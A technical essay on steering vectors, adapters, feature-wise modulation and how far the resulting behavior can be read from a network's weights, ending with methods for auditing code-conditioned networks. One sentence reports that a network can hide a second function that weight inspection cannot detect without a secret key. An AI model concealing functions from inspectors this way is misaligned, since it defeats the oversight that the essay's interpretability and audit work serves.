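Gemma and Llama, Meta's family of open models, have no biases to train, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. An operator can still add a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's vector between two blocks, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. This is FiLM with every scale fixed at 1. A common way to find v is to run the model on texts that show a behavior and texts that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Gradient descent can also train v directly.

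Adding the same vector to every token is equivalent to changing the preceding layer's bias, or giving that layer a bias if it had none. The vector doesn't fold into the next layer's matrix, because a normalization step comes in between. Normalization also means that adding the vector can shrink the original features. Suppose the original features h and the added vector αv both have length 10 and are at right angles. Their sum has length 14.1, so after normalization the original features are 71% as large as they would have been without αv. If αv has length 30, they shrink to 32%. This may be one reason why strong steering makes text less fluent.

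Trained vectors can have a large effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, these vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapters | All weights trained |
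|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models could already reason and that training only amplified this ability. They assume that an added vector can't create new features, which isn't always true. Williams and colleagues proved that biases alone can make a wide enough random layer compute almost anything. Still, it is hard to believe that so few numbers could teach a model arithmetic from nothing.

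The scores near zero also exaggerate the gain. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so some of the training probably just taught the model to use the box. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that the last layer's vector mostly affects the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vectors also worked in other models of the same family.

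### Does a steering vector work on every input?

A steering vector can work well on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined the effect on each input separately. In many of the datasets, steering pushed the model's behavior in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs, and it hardly changed some behaviors. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer that showed the behavior was labeled A or B.

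In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors from prompts written in seven different ways. All seven worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect, and none was clearly best. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that their effects were highly correlated. Whether steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behavior being steered than on the wording of the prompts.

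Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. For example, if one pair differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which leaves out most of both differences. A single fixed shift can't represent a behavior that requires a different change for each input.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds a matrix to the frozen weights:

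W′ = W + (α/r) BA

A has r rows and B has r columns, so the adapter computes r new weighted sums of the inputs and adds each to the output along its own direction. r is called the rank and is often 8 or 16. *LoRA* (2021) emphasizes that the trained adapter can be added to W, so it requires no additional computation at run time. Operators can keep many adapters for one model and switch between them. The system in *Small Is Enough* (2026) stores one adapter per user and uses it to rewrite AI-edited text in that person's style.

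Adapters and scale vectors have different limits. An adapter of rank 1 can swap two features, which scaling a layer's outputs can't do. If the weight matrix W is the 2-by-2 identity, the swap requires adding the matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which has rank 1. A scale vector l changes W by diag(l − 1)W, by a formula in *Closed-form merging of parameter-efficient modules for Federated Continual Learning* (2024). If W is invertible and no scale equals 1, this change has full rank. In a layer with 4,096 features, no adapter of rank 8 can reproduce it, although the adapter has 16 times as many numbers as the scale vector.

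A set of stored adapters fits the bilinear family of Jayakumar and colleagues. Each product B_k A_k is one of the matrices T_k, and the code has a 1 for the chosen adapter and 0 for every other. This conditions the network on the code, but not feature-wise.

### Adapters generated from a description

Stored adapters cover only the tasks someone has trained. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, instead trained a hypernetwork H that turns a description t of a task into adapters for every chosen layer:

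(A_1, B_1), …, (A_L, B_L) = H(t)

The hypernetwork can learn either to reproduce existing adapters or to make the adapted model give the right answers. Charakorn and colleagues found that the second method works better on new tasks.

Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, made the design much smaller and turned it into strict modulation. All tasks share the same A and B, and the description determines only the r scales between them:

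W′ = W + B diag(z) A

They adapted two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, with r = 8, so the whole code has 512 numbers, compared with 3.4 million in a full adapter of the same rank. Replacing diag(z) with a full 8-by-8 matrix set by the description did not help.

Abdalla and colleagues trained on 479 datasets and tested on ten benchmarks that were not among them, including science questions, math and programming.

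| Method | Trained parameters | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | None | 55.8 |
| Description in the prompt | None | 60.6 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 3.4 million | 65.4 |
| Zhyper | 4.2 million | 65.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 110 million | 66.4 |

The last three don't differ significantly. An ordinary adapter trained on all the datasets together, without any code, gives at least nine tenths of the improvement over the unmodified model. The generated adapters depend on the descriptions, since Charakorn and colleagues got lower scores with descriptions that didn't match the task. But on these benchmarks a good description adds little, perhaps because the kind of task is already clear from each question.

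A code should help more when the same question has different right answers. Abdalla and colleagues tested this with questions about the customs of different countries, after training on Reddit discussions. For countries absent from training, Zhyper answered 67.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and one shared adapter answered 64.9%. On a harder true-or-false version, the scores were 36.3% and 29.1%. But Text-to-LoRA did slightly worse than the shared adapter on the multiple-choice questions, so generating an adapter from a description was not enough by itself to improve the score.

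Newer systems put much more information into the adapter. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a whole passage into an adapter, and the model can then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The adapter must therefore store facts as well as select a behavior. To produce it, SHINE runs the language model on the passage followed by learned memory tokens, collects the states of those tokens from every layer, and passes them through a small transformer that outputs A and B. These states contain at least as many numbers as the adapter, to avoid a bottleneck.

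The choice of code can also be automatic. In *MoEGen* (2026), the operator chooses which learned collection of compact codes to install. A router then uses the prompt to pick a few codes from it, and a shared hypernetwork turns them into adapters.

### Generated steering vectors and a comparison with prompting

Hypernetworks can generate steering vectors too. *VISTA* (2026) uses one to convert the values inferred from a person's survey answers into a vector, which it adds at layer 10 of a Llama model. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates the vector from a written instruction, such as to use C/C++ syntax. Its hypernetwork is a trained copy of the language model with some later layers removed, so it is much larger than the vector it produces.

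Each result received a score from 0 to 2 that combined fluency with how well the text followed both the user's request and the steering instruction. On instructions absent from training, with the larger of two Gemma models, putting the instruction in the prompt scored 1.09. HyperSteer scored 0.93 when its vector depended on both the instruction and the user's request, and 0.63 when it depended on the instruction alone. Only the instruction-only vector could be folded into the model's weights, because the other changes with each request.

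In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 23 methods on the same two models. They measured how clearly the text expressed a requested concept, and side effects on fluency, knowledge, math, safety and other qualities. The table gives results for the smaller model on 50 concepts, with requests in English, the language of the training data, and in four other languages. Both measures range from 0 to 2.

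| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Trained steering with a gate (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

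A-PSR steers at every layer and adjusts the strength to each token. Its answers expressed the concept most strongly but drifted further from the request than the prompted model's answers. In both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing more side effects overall. HyperSteer kept its effect on the concept in other languages, but its answers lost twice as much relevance, which a test for the concept alone would have missed.

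These models are small and date from 2024, and another language model judged much of their output. The overall measure weights eleven side effects equally, so someone who cares about only one might prefer a different method. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks.

### What a prompt does differently

A prompt also makes fixed weights compute a different function, and the algebra of attention shows how close this comes to modulation. Put some extra tokens in front of an input. Let S be the total weight that a query gives to the input tokens before normalization, and P the total for the extra ones. If o is the attention output from the input alone and p the output from the extra tokens alone, then

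o′ = (S o + P p) / (S + P) = (1 − λ) o + λ p, with λ = P / (S + P)

*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives this for prefix tuning, which trains the extra vectors directly instead of taking them from words. The result looks like FiLM with a scale of 1 − λ and a shift of λp, but the scale is the same for every feature in an attention head. Both λ and p also depend on the current token's query, so there is no fixed set of scales and shifts to fold into the weights.

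The formula also shows that a prefix's share of the output shrinks as the input gets longer. With S = 9 and P = 1, the prefix supplies 10% of the output. If the input becomes ten times longer and S rises to 90, the share drops to 1.1%. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of trained prefixes in large models to this competition between prefix and input. Long prefixes cause the opposite problem, because they crowd out the input. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that prefixes in deep models perform poorly even though they can change which input tokens attend to which. An earlier explanation had attributed the poor results to prefixes being unable to do this.

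One can nevertheless write a prompt's effect as a change to the weights. Let z be the normalized vector that enters a feed-forward layer without the prompt, and z_C the vector with it. Goldwaser and colleagues use the update

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / |z|²

Multiplying the updated weights by z gives (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C, exactly what the prompt would have produced. The update has rank 1, like the smallest possible adapter. Changing the scales of a normalization layer corrects the remaining difference in the block's output. With these updates, Gemma 3 models gave almost the same predictions without the prompt as the original models gave with it.

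A prompt still differs from an adapter, which applies one fixed change to all tokens. Computing the prompt's update requires z_C, so the model must first process the prompt and then compute a new update for each new token.

People can also read a prompt, whereas a trained prefix need not correspond to any words. Generated adapters fall in between because, according to *vSFT* (2026), operators can store and edit them as descriptions and turn them into weights only when needed. But the description never enters the adapted model's input, so a conversation log won't contain it unless the operator records it separately.

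## What does modulation hide from someone who inspects the weights?

The output of a modulated network depends on the input, the weights and the code, so the weights alone don't determine what the network does. The small network that can act as four different logic gates has the same weights for XOR as for AND.

Experiments with random weights are the extreme case. The random image classifiers of Frankle and colleagues stored everything they learned in their scales and shifts, and the random network of Williams and colleagues stored it in its biases. The weights stayed random, so someone who inspected them would find no trace of what the networks had learned, such as how to recognize clothes or handwriting.

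Most real systems train the weights as well, so an inspector can at least learn from the weights which features the codes can modulate. How much the inspector can determine depends on what they have besides the weights.

| What the inspector has | What this determines | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the modulated network | Which functions some choice of scales and shifts could produce | Which of them the system uses |
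| The generator too | The function for every question, label or time step | What happens under conditions that nobody has tried |
| The code in use too | One ordinary network | How that network works, and what other codes would do |

### A feature's role depends on the code

A common way to find out what a feature does is to collect the inputs that activate it most, but a code can reverse a feature by making its scale negative. With a shift of −1 before the ReLU, a feature F is active when F > 1 if its scale is 1, and when F < −1 if its scale is −1. The two sets of inputs don't overlap, so a description that fits the feature under one code is wrong under the other. With a scale of zero, the feature is never active and looks unused. If nine out of ten codes switch a feature off, a test with 20 randomly chosen codes has a 12% chance of including none that leave it on.

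Even a code that multiplies every feature by the same positive number can change what later layers compute. Many researchers treat the direction of an activation vector as its meaning and its length as the strength of that meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports a counterexample in which scaling one layer's activations, without changing their direction, changed the meaning of activations later in the network.

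This can happen because the thresholds of later units don't grow with the activations. The same article describes two hypothetical features: A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only a car wheel activates both, so a later unit can detect cars by computing, say, ReLU(A + B − 1.5), while another detects cats with ReLU(A − 1.2). A wheel with A = B = 1 gives 0.5 for the car and 0 for the cat. If a code doubles both features, the same wheel gives 2.5 for the car and 0.8 for the cat, so the cat unit activates too.

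Only experiments can show how much this matters in a trained network. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) studied FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that needs only four denoising steps and keeps image tokens and text tokens in separate streams. For many of its feed-forward layers they trained a transcoder, a much wider network that imitates the layer with only a few features active at a time. These features are easier to describe than the layer's own. The feed-forward layer doesn't receive the time step directly, but adaLN uses it to modulate the layer's input, so that input changes from step to step.

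A transcoder that isn't given the time step should do badly if the code changes the meaning of features a great deal. For image tokens, it did about as well as one that is given the time step. In layer 12, both had an error of 0.287 with about 200 active features. For text tokens, it did worse. In layer 6, leaving out the time step roughly doubled the error, from 0.0088 to 0.0174, and in layer 12 the transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. Mazur and colleagues tested only these two layers.

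An earlier experiment agrees with the result for image tokens. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features, on the image generator PixArt. Adding scales and shifts that depend on the time step reduced the error on new data from 0.0126 to 0.0102, which the paper describes as a slight improvement. So for image tokens, one set of features seems to work for all time steps.

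A feature can keep its meaning but stop affecting the output. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the text features for "cat" while FLUX drew a cat. This removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done in the first two steps, but from none when done in the last two. An inspector who tested only the late steps would conclude that these features don't matter. However, the picture changes between steps along with the code. It gets less noisy, and by the later steps the cat is already there. The experiment therefore measures how much the time step matters, but not how much of the difference comes from modulation.

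### Scale values have no absolute meaning

In a layer that scales its inputs, output j is

y_j = Σ_i W_ji s_i x_i

where s_i is the scale for input feature i. Now multiply column i of W by any nonzero number a and divide s_i by a. Each product becomes

(a W_ji)(s_i / a) x_i = W_ji s_i x_i

and nothing has changed. To make this hold for every code, we only have to change the generator. If it computes the scales as s = Ac + d, we divide row i of A and entry i of d by a. The system then gives the same outputs for all inputs and all codes, with different weights. A layer with 512 input features has 512 such factors, and each can be chosen freely. The same trick works for ModLin if its LayerNorm has a learned scale and shift, which can absorb the division.

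Suppose a column contains the weights 0.2 and 0.1, and its scale is 30. An equivalent network has the weights 20 and 10 and a scale of 0.3. Someone who ignored all weights below 1 would discard the column in the first network and keep it in the second. The signs are arbitrary too, since a can be negative. Only quantities in which a cancels can be meaningful, such as the product of a scale and its weights, or the ratio between a feature's scales under two codes.

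Weight decay can remove some of this freedom during training, because it penalizes the squared lengths of the column and the generator's row. If both have the same weight decay, scaling the column by a and the row by 1/a makes the penalty proportional to a²w² + r²/a², where w and r are their original lengths. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so training pushes the column and the row towards the same length. That makes sizes more comparable between features, but it doesn't determine the signs.

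Ordinary networks have a similar freedom. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. In the transcoders of Mazur and colleagues, training penalizes large activations, so it could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the output weights to match, without making fewer features active. To prevent this, they reset each feature's output weights to length 1 after every training step. In a modulated network, one of the two factors that offset each other can be in a generator that the inspector doesn't have.

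The numbers in the code itself have the same ambiguity. Pham and colleagues estimate how many of a code's entries matter with the participation ratio,

(Σ_i |c_i|)² / Σ_i c_i²

which is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and equals the number of entries if all have the same size. It was 18 for REPA and 121 for the original diffusion transformer, out of 1,152 entries each. But take the code (10, 1, 1, 1), whose ratio is 1.6. If the generator is linear, as Pham and colleagues write it, we can divide the first entry of every code by 10 and multiply the matching column of the generator by 10. The scales stay the same and the ratio rises to 4. So the ratio describes how the numbers are written down as well as how the network uses them. Setting entries to zero is a better test because the effect on the images is the same in both versions.

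### Is the fault in the network or in the code?

Dividing the work between a generator and a modulated network also makes it harder to tell which is responsible for a behavior. For example, the image generator BigGAN has a code of 128 numbers for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. For the class "window screen", it produced noisy patterns that people couldn't recognize. Someone looking at them could reasonably have concluded that the network had never learned to draw window screens.

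Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, froze the whole network and searched for a better code. They used an image classifier to judge the pictures and moved the code in the direction that made "window screen" more probable. The new code produced varied, recognizable window screens, so the network could already draw them and the fault was in the original code, which was 128 numbers long.

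The automatic scores would have been only a weak sign of the problem. A standard classifier classified 56% of the unrecognizable pictures correctly, compared with 70% of the repaired ones.

### Codes that nobody has tested

The same network could also draw scenes outside its training classes. Li and colleagues searched for codes for 50 categories from Places365, a dataset of scenes such as plazas and hotel rooms. The nearest ImageNet class to "hotel room" is "quilt", which mostly gives blankets and pillows. With the new code, the frozen network drew bedrooms with lamps and windows. A scene classifier recognized 49% of the pictures made with the new codes, compared with 17% for the nearest ImageNet classes. This comparison is biased toward the new codes because the search used the same type of classifier. But the FID, which the search didn't use, also improved, from 53 to 41.

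Testing random codes would probably not have revealed this. When Li and colleagues added a little random noise to the codes of 50 classes, the pictures hardly changed. With more noise the pictures got worse, and daisies gradually turned into unrecognizable patterns. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the rest of the code space contains nothing interesting. Testing every code is impossible, since even two possible values for each of the 128 entries give about 3 × 10³⁸ codes.

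Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched for codes that would make a StyleGAN trained only on human faces reproduce given pictures. In this generator, 18 layers receive a code, normally the same 512 numbers for each. With one shared code, the search did not give reasonable results. When each layer had its own code, 9,216 numbers in all, the network produced recognizable cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The codes were far from the normal ones. Their average distance from the code of the average face was 83 for cars and 104 for paintings, compared with 31 for faces.

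A search over 9,216 numbers can put much of the picture into the code, so the result doesn't mean that the network had learned what a car is. Abdal and colleagues found outlines of human faces in blends between pictures of different kinds, and they suspect that the early layers still draw a face and the later ones paint over it. The experiment does show that the range of possible outputs depends on who can set the code and how. If users can only pick one of a thousand class labels, a thousand tests cover every code, although not every input. If someone can supply arbitrary vectors, or a separate vector for each layer, those tests are weak evidence of what the network can produce.

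### What researchers met in diffusion transformers

The evidence is mixed on whether modulation makes diffusion transformers hard to interpret, though it is often named as a reason. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX. They list adaLN as a possible obstacle but did not test whether it is one. They argue that ordinary layer normalization is already known to make interpretation harder, and that a version that depends on the time step and the prompt could make it harder still.

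When Shabalin and colleagues trained the autoencoder in the standard way, more than 99% of its features were dead, meaning that they almost never became active, and fewer than 1,000 remained. This happened because most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies in a few dozen directions, which mostly coincide with individual activation features. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% of the autoencoder's features were dead. Standardizing each activation feature separately worked about as well, so unequal sizes among the activation features were probably most of the problem.

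Most of these autoencoders were trained on pictures generated in a single step from pure noise. The time step was therefore the same for all the activations, so changes in it can't explain the failure. A gate that is always large for a few features could still have made the sizes unequal.

*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares a diffusion transformer's activations to find matching points in two photographs, such as the left ears of two different cats. This worked badly at first because a few features are enormous at every location. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, feature 676 averages −44.5, while the median feature has a size of 0.21. If two locations share this value, their cosine similarity is 0.95 even when the rest of their vectors are unrelated and have length 10, so almost any two locations seem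 to match.

As in Stable Diffusion 3, these are the features with large gates, and Gan and colleagues hypothesize that the modulation concentrates activity in them. They did not test this directly by removing the gates and retraining the model, either in this paper or in their later one on local detail. Language models and ordinary vision transformers don't have these gates but also develop massive activations, though mainly in particular tokens. Modulation is therefore not necessary for massive activations in general, but it may determine which features have them in a diffusion transformer.

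The size of an activation is a poor guide to how much it matters to a picture's content. When Gan and colleagues later disrupted the massive activations in Stable Diffusion 3, the changed pictures won 51% of automatic comparisons with the originals on fit to the prompt, but only 3% on visual quality. Someone who began by studying the largest activations would learn about fine detail and almost nothing about what the picture shows.

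The adaLN layer that follows the enormous features shrinks them, and its scales and shifts make information already in the activations usable for matching points. Gan and colleagues therefore read the activations after this layer instead of before it, and set the few remaining large ones to zero. With FLUX, this method placed 67.1% of points correctly on a standard test, compared with 57.7% for an earlier method that used an older Stable Diffusion model without massive activations.

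### With the code fixed, the modulation is known

The best argument against calling modulation opaque is that an inspector can fold a fixed code into the weights. The result is an ordinary network, so every method for such networks applies. For that one code, none of the obstacles described so far remains, because each feature has one scale with one sign and the arbitrary factors have canceled in the folded weights.

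To trace how earlier features in FLUX contribute to a later one, Mazur and colleagues stored the scales, shifts and gates, which are constants for one prompt and one time step. To make the rest of the calculation linear, they also had to fix the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization, and replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders. The value of a chosen feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt, the noisy image and the transcoders' errors, plus a constant.

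The results helped correct a color error in FLUX, which often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The trace for a feature that is active in red areas showed that text features for "stop sign" increase it and those for "white" reduce it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of the text features that contribute to it. Over eight prompts of this kind, the share of pictures in the requested color rose from 36% to 82%, but the change also destroyed the object in 14% of them. Choosing the three text features instead by how often they were active together with the red one gave the right color almost as often, but destroyed the object in 22%.

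The unexplained parts were mostly unrelated to modulation. For image features, about 30% of the value came from errors in the transcoders or errors from cutting the trace short. Because the attention weights were fixed, a trace shows where information flows but not why the model attends there.

Even when the code is known, or when a network has no modulation, a feature's role can be hidden because its effect depends on other features. One text feature in FLUX is active on the word "dog" and suppresses the features for cats. Reversing it alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, so testing that feature by itself would find nothing. Suppressing the dog features alone produced one cat. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 36% of pictures.

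But this argument has two limits. First, fixing the code answers questions only about that code. One trace takes up to 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card and covers one feature, one prompt and one time step. Tracing one feature for a thousand prompts at all four time steps would take up to 111 days.

Treating the modulation as constant also leaves its effect unexplained. In these traces, the shifts become part of the constant, and the scales and gates become part of the strength of each connection, so no part of the trace represents the code. FLUX's code includes a summary of the prompt, so the trace misses any influence the prompt has through that summary. In FLUX schnell this influence is probably small for long prompts, since Starodubcev and colleagues could remove the summary with hardly any loss of quality. In the CLEVR network of Perez and colleagues, the trace would miss all of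 the question's influence, because the question enters the network only through the code.

### Reading multiplication from the weights

The multiplication itself is easier to analyze than a ReLU. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, makes this argument for layers of the form

g(x) = (W_1 x) ⊗ (W_2 x)

He describes W_1 x as a modifier that changes the features in W_2 x. This is modulation with a code computed from the layer's own input. We can write a ReLU layer the same way, with a modifier of 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each unit that is off. We have to run the ReLU layer to find out which units are on, but the bilinear layer's modifier is a linear function of the input, so we can study it without running anything.

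Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a method. Any output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of two input features, which we can write as xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors v_i of Q, with eigenvalues λ_i, then give

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_iᵀx)²

For example, the output x_1x_2 has the matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the output is ((x_1 + x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)²)/4. This decomposition is exact, and if only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors describe the layer well.

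In networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a handful for each digit barely lowered accuracy. One network had learned to rely on pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the examples. Ordinary tests would miss this weakness, but Pearce and colleagues could see it in the eigenvectors. Without running the network, they constructed a pattern on those pixels that made it misread digits.

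The algebra carries over to a separate code. Take a modulated linear layer without its LayerNorm, with scales s = Ac, and choose a direction u in its output. Then

uᵀW(s ⊗ x) = Σ_j Σ_i c_j M_ji x_i, with M_ji = A_ij (Wᵀu)_i

Each entry M_ji measures how strongly code entry j changes input feature i's contribution to the chosen output. It is the product of a generator weight and a term from the layer's weights, so the arbitrary factor a cancels. An inspector who has both the generator's and the layer's weights can therefore read the code's effect on this layer directly, for all codes at once.

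This works for one layer with a linear generator, but most modulated networks have many layers with nonlinear functions in between, and often a deep generator as well. Even in fully bilinear language models, Pearce and colleagues needed sparse autoencoders to find meaningful output directions in the deeper layers, so the analysis again depended on data. Their models were also small and trained for the purpose. Most current language models apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors, so the exact formula does not hold for them.

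*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) proves that a network can carry a second function that is generally computationally infeasible to detect without a secret key, so no method of reading weights can find every function a network carries.

### A code, a long prompt or a mixture

Whether modulation is opaque also depends on what it is compared with. A designer who doesn't use a code still has to give the network the condition, either in a prompt or by concatenating it with the input.

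A code is easier to trace through a network than a prompt, but harder to interpret. In one double-stream block of FLUX, modulation uses 36,864 numbers for a given prompt and time step, and these are the same for every token in a stream. Each attention head computes 2.4 million attention weights across the 512 text positions and 1,024 image positions, and these depend on the image as well as the text. An inspector knows exactly where the code enters and which features it multiplies. But anyone can read a prompt and see that it asks for a white stop sign, while a code is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret without the network's weights.

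Codes and prompts are both easy to log. The 1,024 scales and shifts in the CLEVR network take up 4 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, and a prompt usually takes less. A logged code is useful only with the exact version of the network that used it, because further training can change what the same numbers do. A person can still understand a logged prompt after the network changes.

Joining the condition to the input makes the two harder to separate later. The first layer computes Wx + Uc, and later layers receive only the sum. An activation of 5 could be 4 from the image and 1 from the condition, or the reverse. Modulated activations are ambiguous too, since 6 could be 2 times 3 or 1 times 6. But the code remains available as a separate vector at each modulated layer, so an inspector can hold the image fixed and swap the code at just one layer.

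That advantage is greatest when the code acts throughout the network and nothing else carries the condition. When the CLEVR network has FiLM only in its first block, the question is explicit only there, and later activations mix it with the picture. Self-conditioned networks have no external setting to log, so the inspector has to record the scales for every input.

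## How can a code-conditioned network be tested and audited?

An auditor can start with the codes a system uses in practice, study the network under some of them, and then search for codes that would make it misbehave. Researchers have tried most of these steps on research models, but usually one at a time and for purposes other than auditing. The steps can often show whether an error comes from the generator or the modulated network, but they can't prove that no harmful code exists.

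### Record the codes in use

A log has to record what reaches the network, which depends on the design. *Three Creates All* (2026) explains that a U-Net (a convolutional network common in older diffusion models) passes the time-step vector through a separate affine map at each layer to get that layer's scales and shifts. A diffusion transformer does the same with a module in each block. An auditor who has logged only the shared vector therefore also needs those maps to recover the scales and shifts.

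Logging the scales and shifts themselves avoids this problem but takes a lot of space. For one picture from the largest diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie, they take up 97 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A developer who keeps the exact version of the generator can recompute them all from the class label and the list of time steps. But if someone edits the code after the generator has produced it, as Starodubcev and colleagues did to improve hands in generated pictures, the log must contain the edited vector.

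The log shows which codes are common and how widely each entry varies, but a sample from it can easily miss rare codes. If one request in 10,000 uses a certain code, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore count codes over the whole log, even if they study only a sample in detail. Perez and colleagues recorded the scales and shifts for the CLEVR validation questions, but doing this for a deployed system's traffic is only a proposal.

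### Fold the network for chosen codes

Good candidates for folding are the most common codes, codes for conditions where a mistake would be serious, and codes far from all the others. Before studying a folded network, the auditor should check that its outputs match the original's on the same inputs, up to rounding error. If they don't, the condition may also be reaching the network by a route the log doesn't cover.

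Mazur and colleagues held FLUX's modulation constant to trace the red stop signs. This is equivalent to folding, so the approach has worked on a large model. But folding covers only one code at a time and doesn't show why the generator produced that code.

### Swap codes between inputs

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a network into another. A code swap is the special case in which that activation is the code. *PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with three runs of a language model. The first run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the second completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the second with one activation copied from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it.

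Swapping codes sometimes reveals nothing beyond what ordinary testing would. In the CLEVR network, for example, giving a picture the code of another question is the same as asking that question about the picture. A swap is more informative if the same input feeds both the generator and the modulated network, if the modulated network also receives the condition by another route such as attention, or if the auditor swaps the code at only some layers.

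Here is an example with invented numbers. A network decides whether the object in a picture is metal. The picture goes to the generator, which should adjust for the lighting, and also to the modulated network, whose early layers measure the object's shine x_1 and grayness x_2. The score is

y = s_1 x_1 + s_2 x_2 − 1

where the scales s_1 and s_2 are the code, and a positive score means "metal". Three pictures show metal cubes in daylight, at dusk and in fog. The table gives the score for every combination of picture and code.

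| Picture (x_1, x_2) | Daylight code (1.5, 0.4) | Dusk code (0.5, 0.4) | Fog code (1.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight (0.8, 0.5) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.32 |
| Dusk (0.7, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Fog (0.1, 0.5) | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.66 |

When each picture is paired with its own code, the network answers correctly for daylight but wrongly for dusk and fog. It answers correctly for the dusk picture with either of the other codes, and wrongly for the daylight picture with the dusk code. So the error at dusk comes from the generator, which made the scale for shine too small. The network gets the fog picture wrong with all three codes, although the fog code works on the other pictures. That error comes from the modulated network, whose early layers hardly respond to the shine.

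The auditor can measure the size of the effect as the percentage of the gap to the daylight run that the daylight code closes. For the dusk picture, this is (0.25 + 0.45) / (0.40 + 0.45), or 82%. For the fog picture, it is 0.01 / 1.06, or 1%.

The example also needs a control, because a code that turned every answer into "metal" would correct the dusk picture too. A rubber cube with features (0.2, 0.5) scores −0.5 with the daylight code, so the network still classifies it as rubber. The code (10, 0.4) would correct the fog picture, with a score of 0.2, but it would also give the rubber cube a score of 1.2 and misclassify it as metal. So three failed swaps don't prove that no code works, and a code that works on one picture may be wrong for others.

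*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several ways patching can mislead. The copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behavior may depend on many directions at once. It also recommends control runs that patch unrelated states. A simple control for a code swap is to take the code from another picture with the same lighting. This swap should change little.

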